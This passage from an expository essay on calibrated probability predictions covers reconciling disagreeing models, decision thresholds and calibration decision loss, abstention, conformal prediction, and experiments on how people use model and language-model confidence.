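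But the disagreement can return with other features. Suppose two more features, $c$ and $d$, each occur in half of the people of Maria's type, independently of each other. The rate of illness is 0.9 for those with both, 0.5 for those with one and 0.1 for those with neither. One model adds $c$ to the original two features and gives 0.7 to the people of this type who have $c$ and 0.3 to those who don't. Another model adds $d$ instead and uses it in the same way. Both are still calibrated within the original four groups, but if Maria has $c$ and not $d$, she gets 0.7 from the first and 0.3 from the second.

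We could also add groups for $c$ and $d$, but Gopalan and Hu note that data and computing power limit how many groups we can include. Lily Hu concludes that multicalibration helps with the meaning of scores only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

### Using one model to correct another

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, start from the disagreement itself. If two models often differ substantially, the cases on which they differ form a large group, and the frequency in that group will show that at least one of them is wrong. Their procedure, Reconcile, works like this:

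1. Find the cases on which the two models differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Separate those where the first model is higher from those where the second is.
2. In each of these two sets, measure the gap $\Delta$ between the observed frequency and each model's average prediction.
3. Pick the set and the model with the largest $\mu\Delta^2$, where $\mu$ is the set's share of the population.
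4. Add $\Delta$ to all of that model's predictions in the set. This lowers its Brier score by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of cases.

At least one model always needs correcting in step 4. Within each set, the same model is higher by more than $\epsilon$ in every case, so the two models' averages also differ by more than $\epsilon$, and the observed frequency can't be within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The process must end because each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score can't fall below zero.

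With $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the two-feature example takes three rounds if we leave out a small rounding step. At first, the models differ by more than 0.15 only on people with exactly one feature.

| Round | Correction | Brier score of $a$-model | Brier score of $b$-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| 1 | $a$-model on people with $a$ only: 0.6 becomes 0.3 | 0.2025 | 0.185 |
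| 2 | $a$-model on people with $b$ only: 0.3 becomes 0.5 | 0.1925 | 0.185 |
| 3 | $b$-model on people with $b$ only: 0.7 becomes 0.5 | 0.1925 | 0.175 |

Both models now give Maria a probability of 0.5, the rate for her type. In round 2 the two models were equally wrong about these people, and correcting the $b$-model first would have led to the same result.

Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee only that the models agree, not that they are right. In the example, people with both features still get 0.6 from one model and 0.7 from the other, which counts as agreement, although 90% of them fall ill. If we lower the tolerance to 0.05 and continue, both models reach 0.9 for this group but settle on 0.2 or more for people with neither feature, only 10% of whom fall ill.

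The corrected models are also no longer calibrated. After round 3, the $a$-model gives 0.3 to everyone who has neither feature or only $a$, but just 20% of these people fall ill. Its original 0.3 was right on average for people without $a$, so correcting it for some of them left it wrong for the rest.

Roth and colleagues mention a variant, based on earlier work by Garg and others, that avoids both problems here. It groups people who get the same pair of predictions and replaces both numbers with the group's observed frequency. A person who gets 0.3 from the $a$-model and 0.7 from the $b$-model must have only $b$, so the four pairs recover all four rates exactly. With real models, many different kinds of people can get the same pair.

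Reconcile needs cases that neither model trained on, but not an enormous number. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making two models agree on nine tenths of the population takes roughly 100 times as many cases as measuring the frequency in a single group that makes up a tenth of the population, to the same precision. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the models are.

This is a good answer to the worry that we may have to choose at random between two equally accurate models. It is less helpful to a person about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues imagine such a person, Kasey, in a case where the models agree on 99% of people but not on him. They can say nothing about his true probability, but they suggest that, because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

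Even for Maria, agreement on 0.5 doesn't show whether everyone of her type has an even chance of falling ill, or whether half of them were always going to fall ill and the other half never were. Records of who fell ill look the same either way, as Roth and colleagues observe in a similar example about rain. If someone later finds a feature that separates the two halves, a model that uses it will have a lower Brier score, and Reconcile can start again.

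Making models agree can also make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, construct a case with two patients, the first healthy and the second ill. With one choice of numbers, the first model gives them probabilities of illness of 0.4 and 0.2, the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and a hospital treats anyone above 0.5. The first model is 0.2 too low on average, so Reconcile raises its predictions to 0.6 and 0.4. The models now agree, and the first model's Brier score has fallen from 0.40 to 0.36. But a hospital using the first model, which previously failed only to treat the ill patient, now also treats the healthy one. Du and colleagues propose a procedure that calibrates the models for particular decisions as well as reconciling them.

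### Calibration on the sets that matter

The replies so far try to bring models closer to one right probability for each person. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is one. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to certain features and turns them into a number. Even the probabilities in roulette depend on the method. A player who considers only the wheel's symmetry gives each pocket the same probability, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land better than that.

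A prediction method can still be good or bad, and Höltgen judges it by a broad form of calibration. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

The cases don't need to share a prediction, and the method needs to be calibrated only on the sets that matter for its purpose.

Suppose there are 100 people of each type in the two-feature example. Both models correctly predict 180 illnesses in total. A clinic that treats only people with a family history wants to know how many of its 200 patients will fall ill. The $b$-model correctly predicts 140, while the $a$-model predicts 90. For a clinic that treats only people with high blood pressure, the $a$-model correctly predicts 120, while the $b$-model predicts 90. Each clinic has a reason to prefer a different model, and neither has to decide Maria's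 real probability. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not a problem.

This works well for the clinics, because they care about totals, but Maria cares about her own case. On a set that contains only her, a prediction is calibrated only if it is 0 or 1 and turns out to be right. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with a particular genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to treat this as her own risk, provided she understood it as the output of a method and not as a fact the doctors had discovered about her. But other doctors might have used other categories and given her a different number, and a patient can't tell which number to act on from calibration on the sets that matter to a hospital.

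Höltgen does offer her something. If a method has been calibrated on many past cases, it will usually be calibrated on other large samples from the same population. He shows that the share of samples of size $d$ whose average error exceeds the population's by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$$

and the same limit holds for errors that fall short by that much. Suppose a method's predictions are 0.2 too high on average. At most about 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would make them look less than 0.05 too high. For a single case, the same formula gives a limit of about 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing.

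Höltgen argues that a good record of calibration still gives some reason, however small, to expect an event more strongly when its predicted probability is higher. We can judge a policy for recurring everyday choices by its results over many occasions. But when a person faces only a few grave decisions, such as how to treat breast cancer, Höltgen thinks we can't simply assume that the predictions will be calibrated on so small a set. He suggests that more caution about risk may be sensible in such cases.

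## When a probability is good enough to act on

A predicted probability can be inexact and still be useful, as long as it leads to the right action. How accurate it must be depends on how harmful the possible mistakes would be.

### From costs to a threshold

Gopalan and Hu use the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs her 0.1, and being without it in the rain costs her 0.9. If the probability of rain is $p$, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of $0.1(1-p)$ and leaving it at home has an expected loss of $0.9p$. Carrying it is better when $p$ is above 0.1, so her decision threshold is 0.1. In general, if acting needlessly costs $c_1$ and failing to act when necessary costs $c_2$, the threshold is

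$$t = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

In the earlier example from Bhatt and colleagues, missing a cancer was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. That gives a threshold of 1/101, or just under 1%, which is why the system flagged a patient with a 3% probability of cancer.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the true probability. But Gopalan and Hu show that someone who has only the prediction to go on can use the same threshold with any perfectly calibrated model. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for such a person. "No surprises" means that her average loss will be the loss she would calculate from the predictions. "No regrets" means that no other rule for turning predictions into actions would have given her a lower average loss.

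Model B is perfectly calibrated and gives half of its 1,000 patients a 0.5 probability of illness and the other half 0.1. Suppose that needless treatment costs 3 and a missed illness costs 2. The threshold for treatment is then 0.6, so a hospital using model B treats nobody. The predicted cost is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ per patient in the first half and $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ in the second, or 0.6 on average. The actual cost is also 0.6 per patient, because 300 of the 1,000 patients are ill. Treating the high-risk half would have raised the cost there from 1 to 1.5 per patient.

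Both guarantees can fail to help someone who knows more than the model. Suppose a doctor can see a rash that the model's data don't record. Among patients with a prediction of 0.5, half have the rash, and 90% of those with it are ill, compared with 10% of those without it. If she trusts the 0.5 and treats none of these patients, the average loss is 1. If she treats those with the rash, it is 0.25. The model is still calibrated, but she has a better rule because she can use the rash as well as the prediction.

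Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that arguments for trusting calibrated predictions assume, usually without saying so, that the user has no other information. Yet hospitals and courts often keep a person in charge because they expect her to notice things the model can't. The ideal prediction for a doctor would combine her information with the model's, and would be calibrated within each group of patients who have the same estimate from her and the same prediction from the model.

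### Errors that cross the threshold

Model C divides the patients into the same two halves as B but gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05, when the true rates are 0.5 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, a hospital that trusts C treats the high-risk half. The average loss in that half is then $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ per patient, compared with 1 if they were not treated, so the error adds 0.25 per patient over the whole population.

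Now suppose the loss from a missed illness is 7 instead of 2, which lowers the threshold for treatment to 0.3. The hospital should treat patients with a true rate of 0.5 and leave those with a rate of 0.1 untreated. It will do this if it trusts C, because C's predictions for the two groups, 0.7 and 0.05, are on the same sides of the threshold as the true rates. C's miscalibration therefore adds no loss, but it still makes the hospital underestimate its loss. From C's predictions, the hospital would expect an average loss of about 0.63, but the actual average is 1.10.

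Miscalibration therefore leads to a worse decision only when the threshold lies between the prediction and the true rate. If the true rate is $q$, the extra cost is then

$$(c_1 + c_2)\,|q - t|$$

per case. For C's high-risk patients at a threshold of 0.6, this is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The formula doesn't contain the prediction. Once the prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold, it doesn't matter how far off it is, only how far the true rate is from the threshold. A hospital that knows its costs can therefore tolerate large errors in most predictions, but it needs to know whether the true rate for each prediction is above or below its threshold.

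### Calibration decision loss

A company that sells predictions to many hospitals doesn't know their thresholds. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) proposes a measure for this situation, the calibration decision loss (CDL). For each decision, we take the best average payoff from any rule that uses the predictions and subtract the average payoff from trusting them. The CDL is the largest such difference over all possible decisions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 so that larger stakes don't automatically produce a larger loss.

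In their example, a forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half of the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half she gives 0.6, and it rains on 80% of them. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.5 loses nothing by trusting her, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the true frequency. But someone with a threshold of 0.7 would leave the umbrella at home on days when it rains 80% of the time, so the CDL is above zero.

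For decisions with two possible actions, trusting model C loses the most, about 0.14, when the threshold is just below 0.7. In the example with costs of 3 and 2, the loss is about 0.08 on the same scale. The loss can be slightly larger for decisions with more than two actions, because different errors can affect them at once.

The ECE limits the CDL from both sides:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

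Within these limits, two models with the same ECE can have very different CDLs. Suppose a model always predicts 0.5 and the true rate is 0.55. Its ECE is 0.05 and its CDL is 0.1, the upper limit, because a decision with a threshold just above 0.5 goes wrong in every case. Suppose another model's predictions are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Its ECE is also 0.05, but its CDL is only about 0.003, because any single threshold lies between the prediction and the true rate in only about 5% of cases. ECE doesn't distinguish an error that affects every decision one person makes from one spread thinly over many different decisions.

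### Guarantees that a sample can support

In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL, which is a serious practical drawback. As with ECE, even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on a sample in which every prediction is different. Bairaktari and colleagues proved that any measure that protects everyone who acts on exact predictions has this problem. Researchers have responded either by considering fewer alternative rules or by changing how people use the predictions.

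*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. For each interval of predictions, it adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions for the cases in that interval, then divides by the total number of cases. Its Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest absolute value of this result over all intervals. For model C, the worst interval contains only the prediction 0.7, and the error is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$.

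A person can gain at most twice this number by correcting the predictions before acting on them, provided that the correction is monotone, meaning that it never reverses the order of two predictions. The limit for C is therefore 0.2. A monotone correction can reduce overconfidence, for example by changing C's 0.7 to 0.5 and its 0.05 to 0.1, so Bairaktari and colleagues seem to go too far when they object that considering only monotone corrections overlooks such problems. But if a model's answers are right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 80% of the time when it is 0.7, the limit doesn't apply to the best correction, because that correction would reverse the order of the predictions.

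Gopalan and colleagues worked out more generally which corrections we can allow. The decision loss can be estimated if we limit how often the corrected number can cross any one threshold. A monotone correction, for example, crosses each threshold at most once. Requiring only that the corrected number change gradually with the prediction makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate, but they prove that if all such corrections are allowed, the decision loss is again impossible to estimate from any finite sample. This is because a correction can wiggle very slightly around a threshold and still change the action many times.

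Isotonic regression is a common way to recalibrate a model. It sorts cases by prediction and finds the monotone correction, one that never reverses the order of the predictions, that best fits the outcomes. Suppose three equally large groups have predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the observed frequencies are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The observed frequency falls between the last two groups although the prediction rises, so the method pools them and gives both 0.65, while the first group gets 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with enough data, this one correction does nearly as well for each decision as the best monotone correction for that decision. A developer can therefore recalibrate a model without knowing what decisions its users will make with it.

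SCDL, which Bairaktari and colleagues designed for people who round predictions before acting, takes the other approach. If the SCDL is 0.02, someone who rounds in this way loses at most 0.08 compared with the best way of reassigning her actions, whatever decision she faces. This bound doesn't assume that corrections are monotone. In their experiments, SCDL still tracked the actual loss when the best correction wasn't monotone, while Cutoff Calibration Error did not. Chatterjee and Barber also claim that their rankECE is useful for decisions and can be estimated, though the impossibility result means that any such guarantee must be restricted in some way.

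### Calibration for a particular set of decisions

All these measures apply to predictions with two possible outcomes. With many classes, calibrating every probability usually takes far too much data, so developers often calibrate only the top answer, which can be dangerous. Suppose a model gives each skin photograph in a group a 70% probability of showing a harmless mole, 25% of eczema and 5% of melanoma. In fact, 70% of the photographs show moles, 5% show eczema and 25% show melanoma. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who orders a biopsy only when the probability of melanoma is above 10% would order none, and would miss a cancer in a quarter of these patients.

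Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that we should choose the kind of calibration based on the decisions people will make. A model is decision calibrated for a set of decisions if people can use its predictions to correctly compute the average loss of each relevant decision rule. This gives them versions of the same two guarantees. Their average loss won't surprise them, and they won't regret following the rule that the predictions recommend over another rule in the set.

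Calibrating the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for decisions in which a person either accepts that answer or says "I don't know", while calibrating the full list of probabilities is equivalent to it for every possible decision. Zhao and colleagues propose an intermediate guarantee that covers all decisions with up to a certain number of actions. A hospital choosing among three treatments, for example, doesn't need a guarantee for decisions among a thousand. The data needed for this guarantee grows much more slowly with the number of classes than the data needed for full calibration. Their algorithm adjusts an already trained model, and on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. They warn that the guarantee applies to average losses across a population, not to individual decisions.

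If we know the exact decision, the test is even simpler. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that groups cases by the action the predictions recommend. In each group, the average prediction must equal the average outcome. With a threshold of 0.6, we would check only that the predictions above 0.6 are right on average, and that those below it are too.

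A model can pass this test and still lead to avoidable mistakes. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 0.65 probability of illness, and 55 of them are ill. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.85, and 95 of them are ill. The model passes because the average prediction and the overall rate of illness are both 75%. Yet the hospital would do better not to treat the first group, because their true rate of illness is below 0.6. Kiyani and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee, that trusting such a model is the best policy in the worst case for someone who knows nothing about its calibration except that it passes. Someone with enough outcomes to see that only 55% of the first group are ill should use those outcomes.

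### Acting cautiously on partial calibration

Often we know even less than this about a model's calibration. Kiyani and colleagues suggest working out how badly each decision rule could do under any set of true rates compatible with what we do know, then choosing the rule whose worst result is best. This is called a minimax rule.

When we have checked calibration only within bins, the cautious rule is to act on the bin's average instead of the individual prediction. Suppose the predictions between 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.58, and 58% of these patients are ill. A patient has a prediction of 0.68, and the treatment threshold is 0.6. We would treat her if we trusted her prediction, but the cautious rule uses 0.58 and leaves her untreated. The check doesn't show that patients at 0.68 are ill more often than others in the same bin. Narrower bins bring the rule closer to trusting each prediction,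 but they take more data to check.

With a single bin, we know only that the predictions are right on average, so the rule ignores individual predictions. If 30% of all patients are ill, it gives everyone the best action for a 30% chance of illness. If we know nothing about the model's calibration, the rule picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the loss is 3 for needless treatment and 2 for a missed illness, that means treating nobody.

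The cautious rule does worse than trusting the model when the model is reliable. Kiyani and colleagues measured how much worse on two datasets, using networks trained to minimise squared error. If such a network's last layer is linear and training has converged, the product of its prediction and its error averages zero, which provides a partial guarantee without any extra work. One task was to choose how much capacity a bike-sharing service should provide each day, and the other was to choose how much to invest in housing. The researchers compared trusting the network with following the cautious rule, first on ordinary test data and then with outcomes altered to be as bad for someone who trusts the network as the partial guarantee allows.

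| Task and test | Trusting the prediction | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing, altered outcomes | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, altered outcomes | 0.155 | 0.166 |

*Average payoff in the experiments by Kiyani and colleagues; higher is better*

The cautious rule's payoff was 2% to 4% lower on ordinary data and 5% to 7% higher on the altered data. However, the altered outcomes were designed to favour caution, and the experiments don't show how often real conditions change so unfavourably. Whether to use the cautious rule depends on how likely a person thinks such a change is and how much she minds a bad result.

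### Abstaining

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the theory to work by Chow in 1970, who studied the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $\beta$ for abstaining, the expected penalty for answering is one minus the probability of being right, so the system should answer when its confidence is above $1 - \beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.8.

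Calibration of the top answer is enough to make this the right cutoff, but it doesn't ensure that abstaining helps. The two calibrated models described earlier both have 80% accuracy and differ only in discrimination. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, while the second gives 0.99 to three quarters of its answers and 0.23 to the rest. Answering every question gives an average loss of 0.2 with either model. With the first, abstaining on any share of the questions leaves the loss at 0.2. With the second, abstaining on the uncertain quarter reduces it to $0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.2$, or about 0.06.

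A developer may find it hard to judge how bad abstaining is. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives. The developer can fix the share of cases the system must answer and minimise its errors on them, or fix an acceptable error rate and have it answer as many cases as possible. If the system must answer 75% of cases, it answers the 75% with the highest confidence. Replacing every confidence with its square would make the numbers badly calibrated but leave the choice of cases unchanged.

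Better calibration won't necessarily improve methods that abstain according to a network's logits, although *Know When to Abstain* (2025) counts their dependence on calibration as a weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that a monotone correction of the confidence scores can't fix a bad ranking of answers. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps with abstention. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change which cases have the highest confidence, and some studies found small improvements. Histogram binning is a poor choice because it gives every case in a bin the same number, so a system can't rank those cases by confidence.

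Abstaining at low confidence also misses some cases that a person should see. The snow classifier would confidently label a husky in deep snow "wolf", so it would answer instead of abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* distinguishes rejecting cases where a mistake is likely from rejecting cases unlike the training data. The second approach might not help here either, because the training data could include both huskies and snow.

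### Conformal prediction

Instead of giving one answer or none, a system can give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction is a way to choose such sets so that they contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time on average. It works with any classifier, calibrated or not. Hullman and colleagues describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Collect $n$ labelled cases that the classifier hasn't trained on.
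2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. A high score means the classifier did badly.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores and find the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the lowest. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

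With 99 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If this is 0.80, the set for a new photograph includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. For our photograph with 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, the set is cat and dog.

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. The new case's score for its correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, apart from ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, though the sets will be larger and less useful. It can fail if the population changes, because the new scores may then tend to be higher than the old ones.

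The 90% is an average over new cases and over the random choice of labelled cases. With a particular set of 99 labelled cases, coverage would typically differ from 90% by two or three percentage points. More importantly, coverage can vary between kinds of patient. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for all of 800 common cases but only half of 200 unusual ones, overall coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe these sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee useful coverage for each exact combination of features without further assumptions about the data. Some methods guarantee it within chosen groups, but this takes more data and again raises the question of which groups to choose.

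Even a set with the right coverage doesn't show which of its members is more likely. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible states, A, B and C, whose overall probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A person sees the set {B, C}, with 95% coverage. She might divide the 95% in proportion to the overall probabilities, which gives B about 0.63 and C about 0.32, or she might treat both as equally likely. Neither is generally correct, because the true probabilities depend on how often each state occurs when the method produces this set. Someone who wants the lowest average loss can therefore choose an action using a calibrated probability, but not using a set alone.

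A set is better suited to someone who wants to limit her losses in bad cases. Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani and others that, if she knows only the set and its coverage, the best policy for this goal is to choose the action whose worst possible loss, across the answers in the set, is smallest. For example, if the set contains both a harmless mole and melanoma, she orders the biopsy.

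But following this policy means ignoring any outcome outside the set. Suppose the cutoff is still 0.80 and the patient again has a 3% probability of cancer. The set contains only "healthy", so a doctor who relies on it does nothing. The 90% guarantee may hold across all patients, but it doesn't reflect that missing this cancer would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The calibrated 3% is well above the 1% threshold, so a doctor who used it would investigate.

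## What people do when they are shown a model's confidence

A calibrated estimate of a 3% cancer risk helps a patient only if her doctor understands the number and acts on it. The argument that confidence makes a model easier to interpret depends on people understanding probabilities, and the experimental evidence that they do is mixed.

### The study behind the premise

Guo and colleagues cite *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1996) for this premise, but that paper defends the narrower claim that people reason well about frequencies, such as "3 out of 10". It argues that many well-known reasoning errors arise because psychologists ask for the probability of a single event rather than a frequency.

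Cosmides and Tooby tested people with a problem that many doctors get wrong. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test detects every case, about one ill person and 50 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. In an earlier study at Harvard Medical School, only 18% of the staff and students tested gave this answer, while 45% answered 95%.

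Cosmides and Tooby gave Stanford students several versions of the problem. The frequency versions described a sample of people and asked how many of those who test positive have the disease.

| Version of the problem | Students | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, asking for one person's chance | 25 | 12% |
| Frequencies, with percentages added | 50 | 60% |
| Frequencies only | 50 | 76% |
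| Frequencies, with students marking the cases on a grid of 100 people | 25 | 92% |

The frequency versions also included facts missing from the original, such as how often the test detects the disease. Cosmides and Tooby varied these features separately in further experiments, and they attribute the improvement to giving the information as frequencies and asking for the answer as a frequency. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (Navarrete and Mandel, 2016) links the benefit more specifically to natural frequencies, which are counts that have not been converted into proportions. This fits the students' lower scores when percentages accompanied the counts.

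The study gives Guo and colleagues little support. "This photograph shows a cat with probability 0.67" is a statement about a single event, the format in which the students did worst. But the study also doesn't show that people misread confidence scores, because the students had to combine several numbers, while a classifier's user reads only one.

People sometimes misread a single probability. In 2005, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten days with similar conditions. New York was the only city where a majority chose that meaning. People in the European cities tended to think it would rain for 30% of the time or, less often, in 30% of the area. The forecast leaves out the reference class, which is what the 30% is a percentage of, so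 people supply their own. A language model's "80% confident" leaves it out too, so a user could take it to mean that 80% of a long answer is correct.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Someone who reads a confidence score correctly may still ignore it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, distinguish trust, an attitude people report in questionnaires, from reliance, which is what they do with a model's advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Many studies test for good reliance more loosely, checking only whether people follow the model more often when its confidence is higher. Improving trust or reliance doesn't necessarily make the final decision more accurate.

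Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured reliance and accuracy separately. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. In each case, participants made their own prediction, saw whatever information the model provided, andchose whose prediction to use. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

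Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated. They also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction before choosing and whether the model's inputs included the person's marital status, but neither significantly changed how often participants chose the model.

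Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. The reported statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.20 for this difference in pattern, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation left after setting aside the other effects.

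Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model's confidence was low, the joint decisions were no more accurate than the model's, although Zhang and colleagues had expected people to correct it in those cases.

Nine other participants saw a bar chart instead of a score. It explained the prediction by showing how much each fact had pushed it up or down. The researchers thought the bars might point both ways when the model was unsure and make people more cautious. But these participants relied on the model about as much as those who saw only its prediction, whether its confidence was high or low. With nine people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result doesn't contradict the experiment with wolves and huskies, where explanations revealed one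 glaring fault in a classifier. The income model had no such obvious fault, and people had to decide case by case whether to believe it.

### Why better reliance may not improve decisions

A person who follows a model only when it is confident is varying her reliance as a designer might hope, but she can get fewer cases right than if she always followed it. This happens when the model is more accurate than she is even on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose they each judge the same 100 cases, and each case has two possible answers. The model is confident on 60 cases, where it is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. It is unsure on the other 40, where it is right 60% of the time and she is right 55% of the time. She gets 54 + 22 = 76 cases right if she follows the model only when it is confident, and 54 + 24 = 78 if she always follows it.

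The participants in the income experiment were in much the same position. They were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. If the person in the example had information the model lacked and got 70% of the hard cases right, the same policy would give her 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers.

It also matters whether the two make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on the same 16 of the 40 hard cases, they agree on all 40, so it makes no difference which answer she uses. If their mistakes differ, she could gain a lot, but she needs to be able to tell which of them is right.

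People can better decide when to follow a model's advice if their confidence in their own answers is accurate. Ma and colleagues point out that overconfident people reject good advice and underconfident people accept bad advice. In their experiments, helping participants judge their own accuracy reduced under-reliance on the advice and improved their final decisions, but did not reduce over-reliance.

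*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people fact-checked AI-generated sentences with help from an AI assistant. When software combined the human and AI ratings based on confidence, the combined ratings were more accurate than either alone. But showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them over-rely on it. They contributed most to the combined rating when they saw only search results and relevant evidence, presumably because they then repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes.

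Hullman and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always the right measure of a decision. Given the costs in the earlier example, a doctor is right to investigate 100 patients who each have a 3% risk of cancer, but if an experiment scored the doctor on correct answers, about 97 of those decisions would count as wrong.

### When the confidence is in the wording

Users of language models often see no confidence score and have to judge an answer from how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions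 and from P(True) for trivia questions.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

*How often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one; 0.5 is guessing*

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was clearly informative. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that covered all levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better,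 but this can't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at telling them apart.

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers with the statement "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" that the answer was correct. This statement was followed by a long explanation, a short one or nothing. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths including the statement were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident when the wording was surer, and also when the text was longer. The extra text was no real help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since people rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the statement alone.

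The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. The result is promising, but nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so it doesn't show how people would respond to one over time.

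Matching the wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. With four options, knowing that the model's answer is probably wrong still leaves three others, and most participants didn't know enough to choose among them.

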